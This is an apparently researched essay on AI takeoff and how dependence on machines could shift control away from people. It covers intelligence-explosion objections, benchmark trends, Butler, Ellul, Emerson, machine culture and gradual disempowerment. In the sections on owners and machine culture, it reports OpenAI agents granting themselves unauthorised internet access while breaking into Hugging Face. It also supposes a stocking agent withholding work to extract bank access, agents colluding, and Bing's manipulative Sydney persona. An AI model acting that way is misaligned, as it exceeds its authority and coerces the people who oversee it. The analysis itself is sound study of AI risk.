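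This argument resembles the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Its first premise is that one grain of sand is not a heap, and its second is that adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never makes it a heap. Together they imply that a million grains are not a heap. That conclusion is false, so the second premise must fail somewhere, although nobody can point to the grain at which it fails. Two things can differ clearly even when the boundary between them is blurred, as day and night do.

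The critics are right that no exact date separates tools from self-improving machines. But they would commit the sorites fallacy if they concluded from this that an AI that designs its own successor is just a cleverer compiler. It would be the same mistake to argue that machines must have crossed the threshold decades ago because today's systems contribute to their own improvement and no single step separates them from the first compiler that compiled itself.

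An AI that could find a new improvement in every cycle would behave differently from a compiler or a milling machine. If a programmer writes a better compiler and uses it to compile its own source code, the new version may run faster. Doing the same thing again produces an identical program, so the gain comes only once. Milling machines did lead to better milling machines, but people designed each new one, and the pace depended on them.

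That difference is a matter of degree, and a small change in degree can have large effects. In an epidemic that starts with 100 cases, if each patient infects 0.9 others on average, about 12 people catch the disease in the twentieth generation. If each infects 1.1 others, about 670 do. The number of infections per patient can rise gradually from 0.9 to 1.1, and hardly anyone would notice the change close to 1. At 0.99 the twentieth generation has 82 cases, and at 1.01 it has 122. The reproduction number for AI research, described in the previous section, could also cross 1 with hardly anyone noticing. Historians might then be certain that the crossing had happened but unable to name the year.

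### Overtaking one skill at a time

It is hard to say when machines overtake people because intelligence involves many skills. Calculators beat everybody at arithmetic long before Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. A modern phone would beat Isaac Newton at chess, but no machine has invented calculus from what people knew in his day. Seth told Live Science that current AI is very good at things like coding and mathematical proofs but not so good at commonsense reasoning. If machines pass people in different skills over many decades, no single date in that period is obviously the threshold.

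The last date depends heavily on the test. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten tasks that an artificial general intelligence should perform at least as well as the best human experts. They include writing Oscar-quality screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and no human could pass the whole test. At the other extreme, Alan Turing's test requires only that a machine convince a judge that it is human, and Seth regards this as a test of human gullibility.

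This objection works against talk of "the moment when AI becomes smarter than us", but it is weaker against the argument for an intelligence explosion. That argument requires machines to overtake people at AI research, which takes a limited set of skills, so a machine that is bad at writing screenplays might still be excellent at designing machines. Chalmers suggested that the argument could do without the idea of general intelligence.

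Having many dimensions can also make progress jumpier. In 1903, the first Wright aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner a few years later. Aircraft kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the transatlantic speed record because none of them could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace explains that years of gradual improvement in speed showed up in the record all at once, when aircraft could fly far enough to make the crossing.

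In 1957, intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in the record speed for crossing the Atlantic. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to get across at all, so the first one to succeed was certain to break the record by a wide margin. Anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted this.

An AI system might likewise write and program better than most people for years but remain unable to run a project because it loses track of its aims after a day or two. Fixing that weakness would let it use its other abilities together, so employers could suddenly hand it whole projects, even if its memory had improved only a little with each release.

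### When research gets harder

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines might reach human-level intelligence, but he doubts that they could then keep improving explosively until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He argues that such an unusual claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

One objection is that research gets harder as the easiest discoveries are made. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, grew eighteenfold. On this view, using machines as researchers wouldn't remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves.

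Physical limits also count against a sharp threshold. Transistors are now only about ten times the diameter of an atom, chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. A research loop, like partly automated research, can only run as fast as its slowest necessary part. Software might improve overnight, but any step that depends on new mines or power stations would still take years.

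Thorstad objects that Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with a single comparison, between Turing, who helped create the computer, and an average person, who did not. The comparison comes from the earliest days of the field, when easy discoveries were still available. In Bostrom's model, machines become easier to improve as they become more capable. Bostrom cited Moore's law as support, assuming that research effort had been roughly constant, but it had risen eighteenfold.

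Falling returns don't rule out a sharp threshold, because the standard growth equation already includes them. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. Moore's law supports the case for a sharp threshold better than it first appears to. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in research effort works out at about 15 percent more effort per doubling. If each doubling of chip density had added that 15 percent, the doublings could have continued at the same pace without any extra people. Denser chips didn't add that much effort, because people did most of the research.

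The deeper disagreement is therefore about how much intelligence more computing power adds. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains in performance. He invites his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially.

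Part of this contrast comes from the choice of scale. In chess, every extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. METR's estimates of the length of task that models can complete, made since Thorstad wrote, also give his opponents a candidate for the measure he asked for. That length has doubled repeatedly.

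In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond to critics such as Thorstad. They argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than the strong version and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Their model of when strong growth could occur assumes that twice as many AI researchers do about twice as much research. In an online discussion of the paper, Kirk-Giannini defended this assumption by imagining a machine that copies a talented researcher called Ava. Each copy would be as good as the original, he argued, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker candidates. A critic answered that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. Kirk-Giannini is probably right when there are few copies and the critic when there are many, since the ten-thousandth Ava would be less useful than the tenth.

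Thorstad disputes growth through many orders of magnitude, but his position allows for considerable change. He writes that falling returns may pose no severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Growth far short of many orders of magnitude could still put a company or a government in serious trouble.

### How often technologies jump

Arguments about curves can only show what is possible. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020) studied how often technologies actually improve in sudden jumps. It examined 38 historical trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

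The researchers extended each trend and measured how many years early each new point arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later someone reached 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump counts as a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a jump of ten years or more "substantial" and one of a hundred or more "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for it to stand out.

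A study of 38 trends found 88 substantial discontinuities, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events accounted for those 14, including the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop transatlantic flight in 1919, and the atomic bomb. Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large and robust jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate and rougher count, found a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies.

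These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. Even so, a trend had only about a one in a thousand chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, or about 3 percent over thirty years. Neither of the two AI trends showed even a ten-year jump. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. Two trends are too few to support strong conclusions about AI, and both predate current systems.

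The size of a technological jump did not reliably show how important it was. The first transatlantic cable cut the delivery time of a short message by the equivalent of more than two thousand years of progress, but it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words and broke after about a month. Anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Penicillin was an important drug, but it caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. Jumps were also much more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. The atomic bomb was a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power for its weight, but not clearly a jump in explosive power for its cost.

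The most useful finding for AI may be that, of the fifteen trends whose growth rate changed sharply, fourteen had at least one such change that coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but after a jump in 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, people who see an abrupt improvement should expect further fast progress.

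### Smooth and jumpy measures in 2026

Whether AI seemed to jump in 2026 depends on the measure. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark measure that Cunningham and colleagues used, the best score has climbed quickly but steadily. It rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that progress became about 90 percent faster after April 2024. Since then the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 to 16 points a year, with no sign of a break in 2026.

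A straight line on this index can still reflect exponential progress. Cunningham and colleagues equate 6.5 points with a 2.7-fold gain in computing efficiency. By that measure, 14 points a year equals more than an eightfold gain every year.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can teach itself new skills in unfamiliar visual environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 percent around its release in March 2026. By 24 July the best score was 30.2 percent, which Live Science compared with the near-perfect scores of humans. Six weeks later, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported a score of 62.7 percent on its standard set-up. The same model scored 99.9 percent with software that helps it manage its own working memory, so the score depends partly on the software used with the model.

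The score on one test can leap while the average rises steadily. Suppose that solving an environment takes 20 steps and that one mistake ruins the attempt. A system that gets each step right 77 percent of the time would succeed in about 0.5 percent of attempts. At 94 percent a step it would succeed in about 29 percent, and at 98 percent in about 67 percent. The reliability of each step improves by much less than the score does. The leap on the test may have come when a gradual improvement became sufficient. Someone whose work depends on completing all 20 steps would still experience it as a leap.

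METR's time horizons should help decide between these views, because they have no maximum score. METR gives models tasks of different lengths, measured by how long skilled people take, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, which is small compared with the growth between models.

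The method needs long tasks that models often fail. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the results give little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. METR could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its present tasks. If the horizon kept doubling about every four months, a leading model in September 2026 would be at about 40 hours. A model that had jumped to 400 hours would look much the same on this test. The measure became unreliable just when a jump would have been most interesting, so the lack of a recorded jump is not evidence for either side.

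*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosophical assessment of the recent criticism, concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can safely do within a short time. The objections support roughly that conclusion. They rule out a predicted date, a literal infinity and any single moment at which machines become "more intelligent" in every respect. They also make Bostrom's fastest scenario, a takeoff within minutes, hours or days, very hard to defend. But none of them shows that change must be slow. For example, a capability that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, even though its growth curve has no special point.

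## Can depending on a machine give it power?

Growth curves describe how capable machines become, but an older argument about control requires much less capability. A master who can't do without his servant has to keep him content, even if the servant isn't especially clever, and several writers have thought that people are in this position with their machines. If those writers are right, machines could gain control because people depend on them, without an intelligence explosion or any machine that surpasses people outside its own job.

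### Butler's servants and masters

Samuel Butler's *Darwin among the Machines* is a letter dated 13 June 1863 to the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler, an English writer who was then farming sheep in the area, treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He argued that machines evolved through a kind of natural selection based on their usefulness to people, who kept and improved the useful ones. He compared a simple lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern* and concluded that people were creating their own successors.

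Butler writes that the machines' supremacy is "simply a question of time", but he claims that servitude has already begun. His evidence is that every day more people tend machines and more devote their working lives to improving them. He then calls for the destruction of every machine. Anyone who objects that this is impossible, he argues, proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

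That last step moves too quickly from dependence to servitude. People who cannot give something up depend on it, but servitude also requires a master who gives orders. Butler writes in his letter that machines depend entirely on people to repair and reproduce them, so if dependence alone made a servant, people and machines would be each other's servants.

*Erewhon*, the novel Butler published in 1872, makes a more careful case. Its narrator visits a country that destroyed most of its machines centuries earlier, and he translates the treatise that persuaded people to do so. According to the treatise, people adopt each machine because it serves them, and anyone who holds back loses out to competitors. The population then grows because of what the machines produce, until suddenly giving up steam would be like doubling the population without adding any food. In this way "the servant glides by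 imperceptible approaches into the master", and few people object, because each step makes them more comfortable.

The treatise estimates that people who lost every machine, and all knowledge of how to make one, would die out within six weeks. Its writer fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any machine that already exists. He therefore claims that people are already extremely dependent on machines but not yet ruled by them.

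He also answers the objection that an engine driver can stop his train whenever he pleases. He replies that the driver can stop only at points that others have fixed for him, or when something blocks the line. This resembles the gap between formal and real authority at the hospital. But the people who run the railway fix those stopping points, so the driver's lack of control doesn't show that the engine has any.

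Butler also wrote the opposing case. In his preface to *Erewhon*, he recalls a second newspaper article, which took a different view of machines and grew into a few pages of the novel. In those pages, a rival author argues that machines are extra limbs. A spade lengthens the arm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own together. On this view a machine can't become anyone's master, but some people have far more limbs than others. A rich banker can speak across the world in a second, while a poor man waits weeks for the same news. The rival author loses the debate in the novel, but the main modern objection to Butler is based on the same idea that machines add to the power of whoever owns them.

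### Ends that change to suit the means

In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, the French thinker Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt for its efficiency, including personnel departments and advertising campaigns as well as machines such as lathes. He claimed that technique follows its own logic. When two methods do the same job, people measure the results and take the more efficient one. A machine could make the same comparison, so in Ellul's view the person who seems to choose is only "a device for recording effects and results".

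That phrase comes from a passage in Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977), which quotes Ellul at length. Ellul thought people had already stopped choosing in 1954, and one of his examples was the electricity supply. Separate networks could last for a while, but they cost more and were harder to run, so engineers everywhere wanted to join them up.

Ellul's argument works only if everyone has already agreed on what to measure. Joining two networks may lower costs but also let a fault in one spread to the other, and people can't use efficiency to decide how much risk the savings justify. Ellul says that a method can be excellent from one point of view and inferior from another, so somebody still has to choose between them. He would probably answer that people no longer do this consciously, because they take aims such as happiness or liberty for granted and argue only about methods.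 That may often be true, but it would mean that people have stopped making a choice they could still make.

Winner, an American political theorist, defined the idea more exactly as reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". His clearest case is the American college entrance exam. Schools adopted it to measure education, but because computers scored it, it could measure only what a student could show in four hours by filling in squares with a pencil. Students and teachers adjusted to what the exam rewarded, which changed what schools taught. An official of the testing organization said teachers wouldn't require writing if the exam didn't.

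Winner finds the same pattern in large organizations. They control the markets they sell to, influence the politicians who regulate them, look for a new mission when the old one runs out, stimulate the needs they serve, and publicize a crisis that justifies their growth. After the moon landings, NASA proposed one project after another, and Winner thinks the real argument for each was that the country shouldn't break up the team. American power companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

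According to Winner, such cases were common enough by 1977 to count as normal, though not universal, and he expected them to become more important as large systems spread. He suggested checking this by working out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending fitted his account and how much fitted the ordinary one, in which people choose a goal and then a tool. But he said running such tests wasn't his purpose, and his evidence consists of well-chosen examples.

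The interests of the people involved could also explain most of what Winner describes, and more simply. NASA's engineers wanted to keep their jobs, and Winner mentions cities that needed aerospace contracts. He writes of systems that "seek" missions and "discover" crises, but by a system he means a large body of equipment and the people who think and act within it. The exam is better evidence for his view, since the official who described the damage seems to have been worried by it.

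In *Technopoly* (1992), the media critic Neil Postman divided the change into three historical stages. In a tool-using culture, people use tools for particular jobs, and religion or custom limits what the tools may do. In a technocracy, such as industrial Britain in the nineteenth century, machines and the habits of thought that go with them compete with older beliefs, which survive. In a technopoly, the older beliefs have lost, and people turn to technique to decide what is true and worth doing. Postman thought the United States was so far the only technopoly. In his view, a technopoly's assumptions first appeared in Frederick Taylor's *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), which put the measurement of work above the workman's judgement. His more recent examples included doctors who trusted test results more than what patients told them, and the use of opinion polls and intelligence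 tests.

Postman's stages describe which authorities people trust, so his account doesn't require a machine to have power. The stages are also hard to date or test. A doctor who trusts a blood test over a patient's guess may be right, and Postman gives no measure for separating sensible trust from surrender.

### Power as the other side's dependence

All these writers link dependence to power without saying how much dependence gives how much power, or to whom. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposed an answer for relations between people. He began by objecting to the phrase "X has power", which means little until someone adds "over whom". He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence on A rises with B's stake in the goals that A helps B to reach, and it falls as B finds other ways of reaching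 them. His central claim is that the two quantities are equal, in both directions:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

Two people who need each other badly can each have a lot of power over the other, even if they are equally dependent. Domination depends on the difference in their power. Emerson left the exact formula for dependence to empirical research, but he insisted that it include what a person would give up by using the alternatives.

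A hypothetical courier makes 60 deliveries a day using satellite navigation and earns $3 for each. If she planned her routes from the paper maps she owns, she would make 50. Losing the navigation service would therefore cost her $30 a day, so the supplier could get her to accept a fee increase or a condition she dislikes, as long as she minded it less than losing $30 a day.

Ten years later she has thrown away the maps and forgotten how to plan a route. Without navigation she would manage only 25 deliveries, so losing it would now cost her $105 a day, and the company's power over her is three and a half times what it was. The device may be the same as before, and she still makes 60 deliveries with it. How much skill real drivers lose would have to be measured, but any loss increases the company's power. That power also depends on how much she has at stake. A retired neighbour who drives to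 an unfamiliar place twice a year might be just as bad with maps, but no supplier could demand much from him.

Suppose a rival service would let her make 58 deliveries. Leaving the first company would then cost her only $6 a day, even if she reads maps badly, so neither company has much power over her. But losing satellite navigation altogether would still cost her $105 a day. Many phones can use satellites from the American, Russian, European and Chinese systems, which protects drivers if one fails, but a jammer near the road can block all four. When the alternatives to a machine are other machines of the same kind, people can depend little on each one but very heavily on the kind.

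Emerson described four ways to correct an unequal relation. The courier could place less value on fast deliveries, or she could keep up her map-reading. She could also make the company value her business more, for example by sending it useful reports of closed roads, or she could join with other couriers so that the company had no one else to sell to. The last two work only on a company, because a receiver on a dashboard has no stake in keeping her or any other customer.

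He also described how people who leave the inequality in place may change their values so that meeting the other side's demands hurts less, a process he called cost reduction. This is close to Winner's reverse adaptation. If the courier's firm stops serving farms that are missing from the digital map, and its managers later decide that those farms were never worth serving, the managers feel no loss, but the firm is as dependent as before. People's contentment is therefore poor evidence that they have kept control.

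This kind of theory has some support outside small groups. Nienhüser reviewed research on resource dependence theory, which applies similar reasoning to organizations, and judged it empirically well confirmed. Organizations have managers who can make and refuse demands, so the finding applies more easily to software companies than to the software itself.

### Which is the tool and which is the user?

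One informal test of whether people have become subservient to a machine is to ask which is the tool and which is the user. When the answer is no longer clear, the reasoning goes, the machine already has some control.

A car is a harder case for the test than it first appears. The driver picks the destination and the car gets her there, but she also fuels it, insures it, and waits for mechanics to fix it. *Erewhon* similarly describes a steam engine's stoker as almost as much a cook as someone who cooks for people. Over time, the car also changes what the driver wants. Winner points out that the wish to move about becomes a wish to own a car, which needs roads and repair shops. In a town without buses, she may have no real choice about owning one. Even so, the car isn't using her, any more than roses use a gardener. He works for their benefit when he waters them, but nobody thinks they have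 a purpose for him.

When applied to a phone, the test reveals a third party, the company behind the app. Suppose the phone's owner opens a free app to check the weather and is still scrolling forty minutes later. She used the phone as a tool to check the weather, and the company used it as a tool to hold her attention, which it sells to advertisers. For those forty minutes she was to some extent the company's tool, and the company gained the most.

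An AI agent is harder to classify. Suppose a shop uses one to keep its shelves stocked at the lowest cost. The agent tells a warehouse worker which boxes to count, emails suppliers, and asks a manager to approve each order. The worker is carrying out steps in the agent's plan, so he looks like the agent's tool. The manager set the objective, which makes her the user, at least at first. If she later approves 200 orders a day without reading them, and nobody in the shop remembers how to order stock, she is in much the same position as the hospital consultant with forty seconds for each report.

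The test helps identify people who had been overlooked, but it can't settle who is in control, because one person can be both a user and a tool. It is more useful to ask who can change the purpose, and how hard that would be. The driver can go somewhere else today. The phone's owner can delete the app, though she can't change what it is designed to do. The manager could give the agent a new objective in a minute, but after a year she might no longer be able to tell whether the new one was better.

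### Air, bridges and owners

According to one objection, dependence on a machine gives power to the machine's owner and none to the machine. People depend on air more than on any machine. They would die within minutes without it, whereas *Erewhon* says they would last six weeks without machines. Yet air has no power over anyone, because it has no aims. Likewise, if an island has only one bridge, the islanders may have to pay whatever toll the bridge company charges, but the power belongs to the company, not the bridge.

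Emerson's paper supports the objection. His A and B are persons or groups, and A's power shows only when A demands something that B would rather refuse. Putting a machine into his equations gives absurd results. The courier depends heavily on her navigation device, so the device would have great power over her. The device has no goals, so it depends on nobody, and she would have no power over it. But she can switch it off, and it can't demand anything. The equations make sense if A is the company instead of the device.

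The history of GPS supports this too. The United States government runs the satellites, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate for military reasons. Civilian users had to accept this until the government decided to stop. The satellites transmitted the signal the government chose, both before and after the change.

One reply is that a system can narrow everyone's choices without any person or machine intending it. Winner notes that in a large network of interdependent parts, the failure of one important link can stop the whole network. The people who run it therefore come to see keeping it going as a moral duty, and outsiders who want to change it look reckless.

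The reply is right about control but doesn't establish that machines have power. A mountain range also limits where people can build, but nobody says that it rules them. The reply does show that people can lose control without anyone else gaining it, as happens when nobody can change a decision any more. This can happen with a machine as simple as a bridge, and it is enough to support one part of the gradual view.

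Owners may also depend on their machines. Winner recalls the philosopher Hegel's account of a master who seems independent but relies on his slave for everything. A company that replaces its clerks with software can give the software orders but can't operate without it. Competition increases this dependence, as the treatise in *Erewhon* observed, because an owner who gives up the machine while rivals keep theirs may go out of business.

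Dependent owners can still have a great deal of power over everyone else. In Winner's example, an electricity company could cut off one household with almost no effect on itself, but the household would be affected immediately. The company has less power over a whole city, because cutting everybody off would end its own income. An owner's power is greatest over individual customers, who can reduce it by acting together. This reply suggests that owners are less free than the objection assumes, but it doesn't show that any of their power passes to the machine.

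AI agents pose a more serious problem for the objection because, unlike air and bridges, they choose actions in pursuit of a goal. This matters even if they aren't conscious and don't want anything in the human sense. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, gave themselves internet access that nobody had authorised. An agent could also meet Emerson's condition. If the shop's agent stopped ordering stock until the manager gave it access to the company's bank account, it would be making a demand, and her resistance would depend on how much money the shop lost each day without deliveries.

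Whether this would be the agent's own power depends on the manager's alternatives. If she could correct the objective that afternoon, or switch to another supplier's agent, the refusal would be a fault to repair. If she could do neither, the agent's power would seem to lack nothing except perhaps consciousness, which is not part of Emerson's definition. Switching might fail when she needed it most, because agents from different suppliers could share the same fault or work together. Like the courier beside the jammer, she would then lose all her alternatives at once.

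The objection therefore holds for ordinary machines and for any agent whose objective the owner can readily change. Dependence alone gives a machine no power. It determines how much power is available to something with an objective, and for most of the history of machines only people have had objectives. Butler could not point to a machine with an objective in 1863, so his claim that servitude to machines had already begun was at least premature.

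### Could people still refuse?

Critics often accuse this tradition of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society can only follow. The charge fits Ellul best, at least where he denies that people choose among techniques. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* recalls a joke by Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of radar, that Ellul was pessimistic because he had been "brought up mainly on a diet of printed paper". This is an unfair argument, since growing up among machines doesn't make anyone a better judge of their effects on society. But engineers spend much of their time choosing between designs that work about equally well, and Ellul's account barely allows for such choices.

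Ellul also says that technique advances only by satisfying social needs, and that people are present and deciding at every step. Winner claims that the relation between driver and car is often different from what people assume, but he explicitly rejects the idea that no one is at the wheel. He also accepts economic evidence that markets have strongly influenced which inventions appear. A technological determinist would have trouble agreeing to all of this.

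A better test is whether societies have ever turned down a technology that was ready to use. Austria did in 1978. It had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, supported opening it, but 50.5 percent of voters rejected it in a referendum on 5 November. A month later parliament banned generating electricity from nuclear fission, and Austria has never had a working nuclear power station.

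The Zwentendorf power station was finished and paid for but never opened, which counts against the idea that technique chooses for itself. The vote was extremely close, however, so it does not prove that societies can easily refuse a technology. It also came when refusing was easiest, because no home or factory had yet used Zwentendorf's electricity and Austria could turn to rivers, coal and foreign suppliers. In Emerson's terms, the voters had a stake in electricity but many alternatives to this source.

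Refusing a technology does more harm once it is in daily use, and the harm grows as alternatives disappear, which is how dependence leads to lock-in. In Butler's *Erewhon*, an extreme case, people destroy the inventions of the previous 271 years, and the civil wars that follow kill about half the population. A country also risks more by refusing if its rivals don't. Austria lost little by going without reactors while its neighbours ran them, and it could even buy their electricity, but a country that gave up a technology on which its military strength depended might be less secure.

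## From human-driven to machine-driven culture

Emerson noticed that people in an unequal relation may stop minding its demands, and Winner noticed that people's goals can adjust to fit the available means. In both cases people could still refuse, but they no longer want to. People learn many of their wants from one another, through culture. If they came to learn much of this from machines instead, control over what people value could shift without any machine making a demand.

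Researchers on cultural evolution define culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others, for example through teaching or imitation. A recipe is culture, and so is the custom of taking off one's shoes indoors. Culture evolves through variation (different versions exist), transmission (individuals pass versions to one another) and selection (some versions become more common because more people adopt them). *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives Europe between 1300 and 1600 as an example of change in all three. Gunpowder arrived from China as a new variant, the printing press changed transmission, and a revived interest in Classical ideals changed which ideas and styles people selected.

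They argue that intelligent machines are now changing all three processes at once, and they call the result machine culture, "culture mediated or generated by machines". This definition is broad enough to include any song that a person wrote and another person found through a streaming service's suggestions. Machine-driven culture is a narrower term for culture in which machines do much of the producing, passing on and selecting.

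### What machines do to variation, transmission and selection

Generative models add new variants to culture. The image generator DALL-E combined two familiar things when it drew an armchair in the shape of an avocado. The Go program AlphaGo went further in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, playing a move that, by its own estimate, a human would have chosen one time in 10,000. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Professional players had barely improved between 1950 and 2016, judging by a later program's ratings of their moves, but then they suddenly improved. Some copied AlphaGo, but players also began to find moves unlike those of either AlphaGo or earlier humans.

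Chatbots and translation software pass culture on. A printed book gives every reader the same words, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so it can change what it transmits. If someone asks it to polish a text about a nurse and a doctor, it may make the nurse a woman and the doctor a man, because most of the texts it learned from describe them that way. Repeated transmission tends to strengthen such biases. Communities whose languages have little written material are more exposed to them, although people have also used language models to help revive nearly extinct languages.

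Recommender systems select which posts, films and possible friends a person sees first, often by finding other users with similar histories. When the social network X suggested whom to follow, the users who were already most popular gained most. Companies usually design these systems to hold attention, and people who make videos or write posts learn to produce what the systems will distribute. Selection also works in the other direction, since people rate the answers of language models, companies train the models on those ratings, and customers abandon products they dislike.

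A machine's discovery lasts in human culture only if people can learn it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with 1,155 people, who earned points by making ten moves through a network of links. Few people think of trying the best strategy, which was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three players in the first generation were machines, which had practised on 1,000 networks in the time a person took to practise on six. Each player in a later generation saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched that player's moves.

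Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations found the strategy unaided. In all fifteen mixed populations, someone in the second generation learned it from a machine, and in nine of them people still used it in the last generation, long after the machines were gone. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes a 2022 experiment in which people imitated an AI's better solution but later learners did not adopt it.

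In those nine populations, the machines had a lasting influence on what people did, but people became more capable and no more dependent, because they could use the strategy without a machine. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the opposite case. Brinkmann and colleagues note that its success hasn't yet given scientists new intuitions, so anyone who wants its results has to keep using it. Human control depends more on which case becomes typical than on how many discoveries machines make.

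### Culture without human hosts

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control of culture altogether. It starts from the observation that ideas and practices succeed by being good at spreading, whether or not they benefit people. Some, such as crafts and recipes, spread because they help those who adopt them, while others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

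Until now, both kinds have needed human hosts. Useful practices spread partly because the communities that had them did well. A practice that badly damaged its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others, which limited how harmful a culture could become. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this limit was far from perfect, and it left room for much persecution and war.

Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spread, but people still had to create it, consume it and care about it. AI is the first technology that could replace people in all of these roles. Once machines create, spread and consume culture, a variant of it can survive without benefiting the people who adopt it. Selection may then favour variants that machines can easily understand and pass on, or that benefit AI systems.

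A simple calculation shows the effect of losing the limit. Suppose each follower of a dangerous diet recruits 0.8 new followers on average before giving it up or falling ill. A thousand followers become 800, then 640, and after twenty rounds about a dozen. Now suppose automated accounts recruit another 100 people every round, whatever happens to the existing followers. The number of followers then settles at 500, where the 100 people recruited by the accounts replace the 100 lost each round. The diet no longer dies out, even though it is just as bad for people and no more persuasive from one person to the next.

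However, somebody has to run those accounts and pay for the electricity, and they could stop. The argument about culture therefore needs support from the paper's parallel argument about the economy, in which machines come to control resources without much human involvement. As long as people pay for the machines, their ability to stop paying limits how much the culture can harm them, but it may not limit the harm to everyone else.

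Speed makes the problem worse. People took years to learn to distrust spam and to recognize that social media can be addictive. Kulveit and colleagues call such learned defences cultural antibodies, and they expect AI to test new ways of holding attention faster than societies can develop defences against them. People will also have good reasons to use chatbots, which are cheap and offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others. Those who avoid chatbots will miss more as a larger part of conversation and entertainment passes through them.

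Human culture could be livelier than ever during this change and still have little effect on what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, while their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. In the worse outcome they describe, culture changes too fast for people to understand or benefit from it, and ideologies hostile to humans can persist because machines carry them.

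### The return of Sydney

The paper's example of a machine-carried variant is a personality called Sydney. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes called itself by that name and became emotional, defensive about its identity and occasionally hostile or manipulative. Users posted the conversations online and newspapers reported them, and those texts became part of later models' training data. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, will behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting, and Kulveit and colleagues say that companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this.

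In this case a machine produced the variant, but people spread it at first, because a chatbot that quarrels with its users makes a good story. Training then carried the character into new models without anyone intending it. Selection worked both for and against Sydney, since readers enjoyed the drama but companies trained their products to avoid it.

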